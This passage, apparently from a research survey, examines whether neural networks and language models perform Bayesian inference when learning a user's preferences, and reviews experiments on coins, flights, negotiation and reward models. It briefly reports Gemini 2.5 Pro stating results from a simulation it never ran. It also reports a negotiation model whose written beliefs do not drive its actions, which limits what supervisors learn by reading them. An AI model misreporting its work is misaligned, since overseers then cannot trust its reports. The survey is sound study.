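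Some of the lower bounds in earlier sections assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including Golowich and colleagues' result that POMDPs with informative observations have no polynomial-time algorithm and Chen and colleagues' lower bound for separated latent MDPs. In October 2026, OpenAI said its models had disproved this hypothesis, and independent researchers were examining the claim, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). If the disproof is correct, these bounds would lose their support and faster planners for both problems may exist, unless someone can derive the bounds from a weaker assumption. The theorems that assume only P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE would not be affected.

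So premises 2 and 3 still hold for exact solutions in the worst case, even with amortization. But amortization undermines premise 1 if "needs" means that the assistant must do the calculations explicitly. On the tasks where researchers could check, networks acted like Bayesian agents without being programmed to compute a posterior.

### Where trained networks go wrong

A network may be too small, or remember too little, to match the Bayesian predictor. Genewein and colleagues proved that a predictor without memory cannot in general match it, however powerful it is otherwise. For coins whose biases are drawn from a uniform prior, the best such a predictor can do is always predict 0.5. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent memory with a window of recent steps, short windows made performance much worse. Longer windows restored almost all of it on some tasks but not on others. Mittal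 and colleagues note that current methods can also take in only so much data about a new task at once, and they propose updating the answer over a series of small batches instead.

Training may also fail to find the best network. In Genewein and colleagues' experiments, networks of the same design sometimes reached noticeably different accuracy depending on their random starting weights. Training for reward is even less reliable. In the Minecraft game, standard PPO optimized the same shared reward as AssistanceZero, but the assistant it produced barely helped, so its policy was far from Bayes-optimal.

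The hardest errors to detect arise when new tasks differ from the training tasks, partly because a good network reproduces its training prior. Suppose a network has trained only on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and then sees 52 heads in 100 flips. It should predict heads with probability 0.80, because that result is 256 times as likely with the 0.8 coin as with the 0.2 coin. An exact Bayesian with the same prior would make the same mistake. In value learning, an assistant that has trained only with simulated people who love scenery or speed would become just as confident that a commuter loves one of them, even if the commuter cares about neither.

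A network can also depart from Bayes' rule on inputs unlike its training data. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All of them performed worse relative to the exact algorithm as the sequences grew, though none failed completely. In another test, they changed how often the coin switched. Networks trained under one of the priors performed slightly better than the exact algorithm for that prior, and those that had matched it most closely tended to perform worst.

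Zhu and colleagues found a much larger failure with real weather data. They trained networks to predict temperatures using data from the first half of 2019, and chose the networks' settings using the last two weeks of that period. On those two weeks, a network that also saw two related datasets clearly outperformed one that did not. On the second half of the year, the network with the extra data had an average squared error of 1.254, compared with 0.007 for the one without it. When the training data covered the whole year, the extra data improved predictions, even for 2020.

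## Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Researchers trained the networks in the last section on tasks drawn from a known prior. A large language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Yet it can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. If this in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, language models may already perform some of the inference that value learning requires.

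The statement "in-context learning is Bayesian" can mean three different things:

- The model's predictions match those of a Bayesian predictor.
- The model's internal activity encodes a posterior over whatever produced the text.
- The model reaches its predictions by applying Bayes' rule, weighing hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence.

A network can match a Bayesian's predictions without applying Bayes' rule. If the prior over a coin's bias is uniform, the network can count heads and flips and output (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is exactly the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads. An observer could work out the posterior from the two counts in the network's memory, but the network never compares one possible bias with another.

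Systems with different beliefs can also make the same predictions. The two assistants that disagreed about the commuter's goal made the same prediction for one morning and differed only in their predictions over several mornings. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use longer predictions to recover a network's beliefs without examining its internals. They let the network continue a sequence of coin flips for a long time, record the overall share of heads, and repeat this many times. If the network behaves like a Bayesian, the recorded shares are samples from its posterior over the coin's bias.

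They tried this on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the samples closely tracked the exact posterior, whose mean is 0.18. With no flips, the samples tracked the uniform prior.

Matching predictions would be enough to weaken premise 1, but for an assistant that has to act, it also matters whether the model represents θ internally.

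### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept behind its prompt. They treat the training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that generate text while moving between unobserved states. Each process stands for a type of text, such as biographies or news articles. The best predictor of text from this mixture is again the posterior predictive, here averaged over concepts instead of values of θ.

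The examples in the prompt "Chopin: Polish. Verdi: Italian. Haydn:" fit two concepts, the composer's nationality and native language, so a Bayesian predictor would divide its probability between "Austrian" and "German". If the prompt then continues with "Austrian", only nationality still fits.

Hardly any training document looks like this prompt, which strings together separate examples. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the theory of Xie and colleagues allows for some mismatch between prompts and training text, but it makes other strong assumptions. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, point out that the theory's explanation of the nationality task requires similar text about different people to appear close together in the training data.

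If the theory is right, identifying the concept takes little evidence. A Bayesian predictor assigns any text at least P(concept) times the probability that the correct concept assigns it, so its total log loss exceeds that concept's by at most log₂(1/P(concept)) bits, however long the text is. With 1,024 equally likely concepts, that is 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per token over 100 tokens. The same quantity limits the number of rejected suggestions in Fern and Tadepalli's helper-action MDP. It does not limit the computation needed to average over the concepts.

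### Transformers against an exact predictor

Nobody can compute the ideal prediction for ordinary text, so the closest comparisons use artificial sequences. In *Learning Source Structure* (October 2026), Feder and Urbanke trained transformers with up to 26 million parameters on several families of random sources, drawing new source parameters for each sequence. They compared each network with an exact Bayesian predictor, which knows the family and the prior but not the source parameters of the current sequence.

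One experiment used the two coin priors from the last section. A network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, both predicted flips of coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between exact predictors using the same two priors was 2.290 bits.

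A harder source had 16 symbols, each standing for a cell in a hidden grid with two rows and eight columns. The row and the column changed independently at each step, and every new sequence assigned the symbols to the cells afresh. The exact predictor sums over all the assignments. Even if we ignore the order of the rows and columns, there are about 260 million. The table gives each predictor's extra loss compared with one that knows the sequence's parameters:

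| Predictor | Extra bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 |
| Bayesian that ignores the grid | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The smaller networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor with no information about the grid, while the larger ones nearly matched the exact answer. The larger networks also had more training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their size. Across the sources with hidden structure, the largest models came within 0.01 bits per token of the exact predictor. This is stronger evidence for amortized inference than the earlier coin experiments, because the exact calculation here is a very large sum.

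A network could match the exact predictor on familiar sources and still respond differently to unfamiliar ones. To test this, Feder and Urbanke took networks that had trained on an 8 × 8 grid with a fixed assignment of symbols to cells, and scrambled the symbols. The exact predictor goes on reading each symbol as its old row U and column V, and assumes that the two move independently. After scrambling they do not, so its extra loss never falls to zero. It approaches

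H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U′ and V′ are the next row and column and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The difference is the information that a predictor loses by treating rows and columns separately.

In one setting, this formula gives a limit of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the exact predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. In another setting, the losses were 1.039 and 1.040. The transformer therefore reproduced the exact predictor's errors as well as its correct predictions.

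These results are about predictions, and Feder and Urbanke say that a matching loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior. They suggest that the network's attention layers, which select and combine earlier tokens, tally the relevant evidence, and that other layers turn the tally into a prediction. This would be more like applying the (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) rule than comparing hypotheses, but they have not yet tested this idea.

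There is more direct evidence that networks can encode a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues describe how Shai and colleagues trained transformers on hidden Markov models and found a linear formula that converts the network's internal activity into the exact posterior over the hidden state. Mikulik and colleagues had used a neural network as the translator, and warned that a translator can sometimes recover the right counts even from an untrained network. The linear result is more convincing because a linear formula can do much less computation of its own. Still, being able to read out a posterior does not prove that the network uses it.

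### When there are only so many tasks

Feder and Urbanke's networks had an unlimited supply of new sources during training, but an assistant's training data would cover only a limited number of people. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the number of training tasks is limited. Each task is a list of eight weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight inputs and their weighted sum plus noise, and predicts the sum for new inputs. Inferring reward weights from someone's ratings of outcomes is the same problem.

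If the training set contains M weight lists w₁, …, w_M, the predictor with the lowest training loss estimates the weights as

Σ wᵢ × exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that wᵢ makes on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is Bayesian inference with the training set as the prior. It works badly for new tasks, because its estimate is always an average of lists it has already seen.

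With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like this predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to depart from it. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task could bring the transformers closer to the training-set predictor, while above it, more examples brought them closer to ridge regression, the best method when the weights could be any draw from a Gaussian distribution. Above the threshold, they solved new tasks almost optimally, although a lower training loss was possible.

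Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. But ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior, so the network's predictions match those of a Bayesian whose prior is broader than the training set. Smoothing over the training tasks does not seem to explain this. When Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the training-set prior with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, the transformer still did better than a Bayesian with that prior.

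These results are therefore better described as Bayesian inference with a different implicit prior than as a failure of Bayesian inference. But if we choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, we can make a great deal of behaviour look Bayesian. The claim is informative only if the same prior also predicts behaviour we didn't use to choose it, as in Feder and Urbanke's test with scrambled symbols.

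The prior can also change during training. Aswadi and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with 32 tasks and found that the network's recovered beliefs first approached those of a Gaussian prior and later moved towards the training set. Earlier work had found the same pattern from predictions alone. With eight tasks, the recovered prior matched the training set, but on unfamiliar prompts the recovered beliefs matched neither prior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network had departed from both priors or their method had stopped working.

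In practice, the prior depends on the size of the network, the length of training and the choice of tasks. A designer who trained an assistant on a few dozen simulated people could expect it to treat every user as one of them or a mixture of them. If it were trained on thousands, it might learn to help users unlike any of them, but the designer could not determine its prior from the list of simulated people alone.

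Making the training tasks more varied also has a drawback. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare task distributions that differ in how often extreme tasks occur. More frequent extreme tasks help a model identify the right task when conditions change, but make it generalise worse when training data is scarce.

### A test that needs no prior

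Nobody knows what prior a language model has learned from internet text, so *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a property that holds for every prior, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian's predictions should not change, on average, when it updates on data sampled from its own predictions.

Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen three heads in four flips, so it predicts heads with probability 4/6. It now imagines the next flip. With probability 4/6 it imagines heads, which raises its prediction to 5/7, and with probability 2/6 it imagines tails, which lowers its prediction to 4/7. The average is

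(4/6) × (5/7) + (2/6) × (4/7) = 4/6

which is where it started. A sequence whose expected future value always equals its current value is called a martingale. If the prediction had instead risen to 0.80 or fallen to 0.55, the average would have been 0.72, and the model would have become more confident of heads without seeing another flip. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

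Such drift would be a problem for an assistant that plans. To decide whether to ask a question, it has to simulate the possible answers and what it would believe after each. If simulating answers shifts its beliefs in one direction, it will misjudge the value of asking.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old models now. They gave the models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version that used text about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian.

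That conclusion is too strong if it includes approximate inference. Falck and colleagues themselves note that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The test also assumes that the model treats the order of the flips as irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspects that somebody may swap the coin will expect their predictions to drift back towards those for an average coin. The failures are still evidence against accurate inference about a coin that never changes, which is the relevant case for value learning with a fixed θ.

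Newer models show a milder version of the problem on more ordinary tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in their context. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with five the model had given separately removed most of the drift, and further training also reduced it.

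A model's beliefs can settle without being correct. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama scored 78% when asked directly but only 50% when the researchers averaged a long run of repeated answers. Starting the list with five separate answers brought the score back to 78%. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

### Poor priors or poor updating

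A model's answer may differ from the Bayesian one because of its prior or because of how it handles evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate the two with small open models, mostly from 2024. They first asked for the outcome of a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Example flips worked much better, and as few as three improved the predictions significantly.

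Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 100 flips, with the probability of heads falling from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. To describe how the predictions changed, they used a version of Bayes' rule that forgets. After each flip, it multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor γ and then adds the new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1. For smaller values, the total weight of the evidence can never exceed that of 1/(1 − γ) flips. The best-fitting values for three pairs of models, with this limit in brackets, were:

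| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to poor priors and describe the updating as broadly Bayesian, but their fitted values suggest that updating causes more of the deviations than they conclude. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the latest two flips carry 78% of the total weight. An assistant that learned this way would largely forget a year of scenic mornings after two fast ones. Some forgetting is reasonable when a coin's bias might change, as it did in this test, but a single change in 100 flips would not justify relying so heavily on the last two.

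*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in larger models. The study showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins better but frequently became too confident, predicting values close to 0 or 1 when the exact answer was far from either. The smallest models could also give visibly different answers when the same flips came in a single message, which would make no difference to a Bayesian.

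In another of their tests, models read a person's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted the person's rating of one more film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions, so a model can infer a person's type without making good use of it.

### Working out the posterior in writing

All these coin tests measure the model's immediate prediction, but current models can also reason in writing before they answer, which lets them apply Bayes' rule explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests this on artificial problems with known posteriors. Without written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B picked the most probable hypothesis on a simple problem but gave the hypotheses the wrong probabilities. With reasoning, it calculated the exact posterior.

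On a harder problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the right model and correctly identified the exact calculation as intractable. It then reported results from a simulation it had not run. When it could execute code, it wrote a correct simulation and produced a posterior about as good as the reference answer.

This is the clearest evidence that a language model can compute by Bayes' rule, although it does so in text and code rather than within a single prediction. It does not help rebut premise 1, because the model is carrying out the calculation explicitly, which is as hard for it as for any other program. Gemini handled the difficult case in the usual way, by sampling.

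Written reasoning is also less useful when nobody states the probabilities. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether to convict in simulated court cases. Their beliefs roughly followed Bayesian updating but deviated from it in predictable ways, and telling them to update like a Bayesian did not remove the deviations. An assistant is in a similar position because nobody tells it how likely a person who loves scenery is to take the fast road.

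## Whether language models infer preferences

A person's choice is usually evidence about several preferences at once. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn preferences from choices. It simplifies a flight-booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). Exact Bayesian inference is easy in the simplified game, so the researchers could measure how far each model fell short of it.

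### Recommending flights

In each of five rounds, a simulated user wants one of three flights. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled between 0 and 1. The user's θ is a list of four weights, each equal to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward for a flight is the weighted sum of its features. Excluding the list of all zeros, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. The assistant recommends a flight, and the user then reveals which one has the highest reward.

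The exact Bayesian assistant starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it crosses off every user who would have chosen differently. Suppose the three flights differ only in stops and price:

| Flight | Stops | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 |

Someone who wanted only a low price would take C, and someone who wanted only few stops would take B. If the user takes A, the remaining candidates are the 25 with a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on stops, and the 24 who care about neither and might have taken any of the three. This choice is unusually revealing because it leaves only 49 candidates, whereas about 208 would remain if each flight were equally likely to be the favourite beforehand.

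The assistant then averages the remaining weights and recommends the flight with the highest reward under that average, which is also the flight with the highest expected reward. Its accuracy is not quite an upper bound, though Qiu and colleagues treat it as one. If two of three remaining sets of weights give flight A a slightly higher reward than flight B, and the third gives B a much higher reward than A, the assistant may recommend B, although A is more likely to be the favourite.

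After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights:

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

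All these models are old now. Most improved little after the first round, although Llama 3 70B improved more than the human participants did.

Neither asking Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step nor giving it 30 rounds of evidence helped. Its accuracy was only 38% even when Qiu and colleagues put the exact assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt. Much of its difficulty was therefore in applying preferences rather than inferring them. The researchers also asked the model to rate each of the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from these ratings. This gave an accuracy of 48%, compared with 37% for the model's own recommendations. Samanta and colleagues' film test showed a similar gap between inferring preferences and using them.

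### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 simulated conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant in these conversations always recommended the flight the user wanted, even in the first round, when it had no evidence. In the other, the exact Bayesian assistant made the recommendations, so many of them were wrong. The wrong guesses turned out to be better teaching material than the correct answers:

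| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

In theory, both methods should work. A model trained on correct answers minimizes its expected log loss by giving each flight the probability that the user wants it, given the earlier choices. But correct answers are a noisy target because they also depend on preferences that the earlier choices have not revealed. The Bayesian assistant's guesses are less noisy because they depend only on evidence that is also in the model's input. Noise may not fully explain the results, though, because training on more conversations brought no significant improvement.

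The training also helped on tasks the models had not practised. In a hotel task with the same structure, Gemma's accuracy was 37% before training, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses. In a shopping task with real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. Qiu and colleagues could not build an exact Bayesian assistant for the shopping task, because the space of possible preferences was too large and too hard to specify.

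In another test, 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights themselves. The original models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, and they outperformed the exact assistant. The exact assistant was at a disadvantage because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. Like the rule in Fern and Tadepalli's helper-action MDP, it permanently rules out a person's true preferences after one inconsistent choice. A Bayesian assistant with a Boltzmann-rational human model would have been a fairer comparison.

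### Looking inside the trained models

A model could match the exact assistant's recommendations without representing any beliefs about the user. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma.

The first tests measured the models' behaviour. In the fifth round, the model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers and about a third for the original model. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, which is correct when θ is fixed. The Bayesian-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the exact assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's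 second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on correct answers.

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to predict some quantity. Here, the quantity was the exact assistant's belief about each of the user's four weights. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's output and the exact belief before the final choice, for which a uniform guess gives about 0.66. The probes reached 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers, but did little better than a uniform guess for the original model. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers, from about the 15th of 42.

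This is good evidence that training added information about the user's preferences, but not that the model uses it. When a probe recovered a more accurate belief, the model's recommendation probabilities were not significantly closer to the exact assistant's.

The next test changed the model's beliefs directly. For each feature, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training examples in which the exact assistant assigned the highest probability to the user wanting a high value, and averaged the model's internal activity over them. They did the same for low values. They then mixed one of these averages into the model's activity during a new conversation. If the model relies on its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the exact assistant's would change under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. The Bayesian-trained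 model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52. Mixing in random activity of the same size had almost no effect.

The score of 0.77 suggests that beliefs influence the recommendations, but the intervention was broad. It replaced half the activity at 33 consecutive tokens in each of eight layers, because changing a single token in a single layer had no effect. The random control shows that disturbance alone does not explain the result, but the averages may have carried other information from those 500 examples. Tsvilodub and colleagues also chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian-trained model, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage. The effect was weaker for Llama and close to chance for Qwen.

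There is even less evidence about how the models turn beliefs into recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs they had decoded into the exact assistant's formula. For Gemma after Bayesian training, the formula's recommendations agreed with the exact assistant's 86% of the time, slightly more than the model's own 84%. After training on correct answers, the figures were 78% for the formula and 69% for the model. They conclude that the Bayesian-trained model uses its beliefs about as well as possible, while the other does not use some of what it has inferred. For Qwen, however, the formula improved agreement by about the same amount after either kind of training. Even where the formula and the model score almost the same, the model may reach its recommendations by another method.

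Finally, they tested whether the model updates its belief after each round by blocking some of the connections that let it use earlier text. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the final recommendation could draw directly only on the latest feedback, so that the model had to carry its belief forward. It fell only to 68% when the model could draw on every round but could not build up a belief along the way. The model therefore seems to gather evidence from the whole conversation at once, although neither restriction matched its normal computation. For a fixed θ, updating after each round and combining all the evidence at once give the same posterior.

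### Choosing what to ask

The flight models learn from whatever choices the user happens to make. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a model to choose its own questions as well. Their teacher is a small Bayesian program that keeps an approximate posterior and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. For a possible question a with answer y, this is

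gain(a) = H(y | a) − Σ b(θ) × H(y | θ, a)

where b is the current belief and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now, and the second is how uncertain it would still be if the program knew θ. If the user answers yes-or-no questions without error, the second term is zero, and the best question is the one whose answer is closest to a coin toss.

Maximising information gain takes much less computation than Bayes-optimal planning, but it does not always pick the most valuable question. Once the commuter has taken the scenic route one morning, watching for another morning has an expected information gain of 0.13 bits, but neither outcome would change the holiday booking. The teacher also looks only one answer ahead.

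Li and colleagues used three tasks. In the film task, the user's θ is a list of eight weights on film attributes. The assistant asks the user to compare ten pairs of films they have seen, and then recommends one of 40 they have not. In the circuit task, the assistant has to work out the contents of three small logic circuits by testing inputs. In the third task, it guesses a secret word with the help of feedback on each letter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the teacher's questions and its beliefs, which the model wrote out before each action:

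| Measure | Original model | Trained model | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the user's favourite film | 3.2% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Film ranking score (out of 100) | 50.4 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| Gets all three circuits right | 0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Average attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the benchmark's published results, scored 84.3 on film ranking. It decoded 39.8% of individual circuits, while the trained model decoded 97.4%. Gemini had no special training for these tasks, so the comparison is stronger evidence of the value of a good teacher than of the limits of language models.

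Good questions mattered a great deal. A model whose teacher asked random ones recommended the favourite film only 17.6% of the time. A more accurate posterior in the teacher helped less consistently. It raised the rate of recommending the favourite film from 34.5% to 40.9%, but on circuits the model with the exact teacher did worse, getting 84.0% fully correct. Models that imitated Llama 3.1 70B instead of the Bayesian program asked well-formed questions but almost never solved the circuits.

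When Li and colleagues trained a model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the original model. This seems to conflict with *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), in which van Steenkiste and Linzen, who also worked on the flight study, suggest that models can learn the core principles of Bayesian inference from such training. But hotel booking is much more similar to flight booking than word guessing is to circuit decoding. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the model always chose from a few options and then saw the right answer. Together, the two studies suggest that models learn to infer preferences in a particular kind of interaction rather than learning a general method of inference.

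### Written beliefs

Li and colleagues also trained models to imitate only the teacher's questions and final answers. On circuits this worked almost as well, because the answers to the questions are part of the solution. On films, the share of favourites fell from 34.5% to 8.5%. These models asked reasonably informative questions but failed to combine the users' answers into a recommendation. An exact calculation from the same answers recovered much of the lost accuracy. Writing down estimated weights and then a score for each film broke this calculation into manageable steps.

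Written beliefs would also let people check what an assistant thinks they want, but only if the assistant acts on them. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) tested this in a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three items in one of six possible orders. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from a Bayesian teacher to write a probability for each ranking before making or answering an offer.

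The written probabilities were informative but not very accurate. Their average squared error was 0.114, compared with 0.085 for the teacher and 0.139 for giving every ranking the same probability. But when Cui and Lin replaced them with certainty in the true ranking, the model's action changed on only 1.5% of turns. Certainty in a false ranking changed it on 1.8%. A model trained without written beliefs negotiated slightly better. The beliefs and actions apparently came from separate computations, so a supervisor would learn little about why the model had acted by reading its beliefs.

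Li and colleagues report that their film model almost always recommended the film it had scored highest. Results were much worse without written beliefs, which suggests that the scores caused the recommendations at least in part, though the agreement between them would not show this alone. A model may depend on what it writes mainly when the task is too hard to do without writing.

Cui and Lin's teacher also updated poorly one message at a time. It uses a language model to score how well the conversation fits each ranking, and it works only if the model is given the whole conversation each time. When it scored each new message separately and multiplied the scores, as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence, the resulting probabilities were worse than a uniform distribution over the rankings. Messages in a conversation depend on each other, and the scores were not accurate probabilities.

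### Reward models that learn from examples

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by a standard fixed during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces one that can adapt to a new standard using examples in its input. It takes up to 64 pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer somebody preferred, and then evaluates a new pair.

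The model outputs a distribution over z, the probability that the person prefers the first answer. This is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, with two parameters:

z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

Here μ is the average and τ measures confidence. With μ = 0.75, a τ of 4 leaves z very uncertain, while a τ of 400 confines it to values close to 0.75. If the person did prefer the first answer, the training loss is

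−E[log z] + λ × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ uniform)

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second penalises confidence. If λ = 1, the best output for a single labelled pair is μ = 2/3 and τ = 3. This is the exact posterior after one observation with a uniform prior.

Hong and colleagues use a much smaller λ, 0.1 divided by the number of examples in the input, and prove that the best τ is then 2 + 1/λ. With 16 examples, this treats one label like 160 observations. This ideal confidence depends only on the number of examples, not on how much they reveal about the new pair, so an assistant should not treat τ as a measure of what it still needs to learn about someone.

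The examples do change the model's judgements. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. The best fixed reward model in the comparison scored 70.2%, so on ordinary preferences the examples mostly brought the model level with a fixed one. The main advantage of using examples is that they can change which answers the model prefers. When they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model learned to prefer these with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed reward model cannot do. Whoever supplies the examples therefore controls the standard the model applies, including whether it is a harmful one.

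Hong and colleagues also reversed some of the labels and checked how often the model followed the reversed preference. They counted the model as well calibrated if reversing 30% of the labels led it to make the reversed choice 30% of the time. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the penalty on confidence and 0.10 with it. This is an odd standard for Bayesian inference, because if 30% of the labels were reversed at random, the best guess for every new pair would still be the original preference.

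### When nobody lists the features

In the flight task, the prompt names the four features that could matter, and the model only has to infer their weights. The film and negotiation tasks are similar. In open-ended value learning, the assistant also has to work out which features matter, and these may include some that no designer thought of.

Language can help, because the words people use carry information beyond the choice itself. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" has probably told the assistant more about their taste in airlines than about prices, even if it is also the most expensive flight. Lin and colleagues captured this with a human model that has two parts:

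P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here, u is what the person says. The first part assumes that people choose words to get the right flight now, and the second assumes they choose them to describe their preferences in general. In games between human players, this model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than one that treated language only as a description of actions, but it still needs a fixed list of eight features.

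*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 simulated histories, each with eight past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each preference is stated in ordinary language, such as wanting instructions in numbered micro-steps with a check after each major section, and applies only in a certain context. For example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. Given a new request, the model has to identify which preference applies, without a list to choose from.

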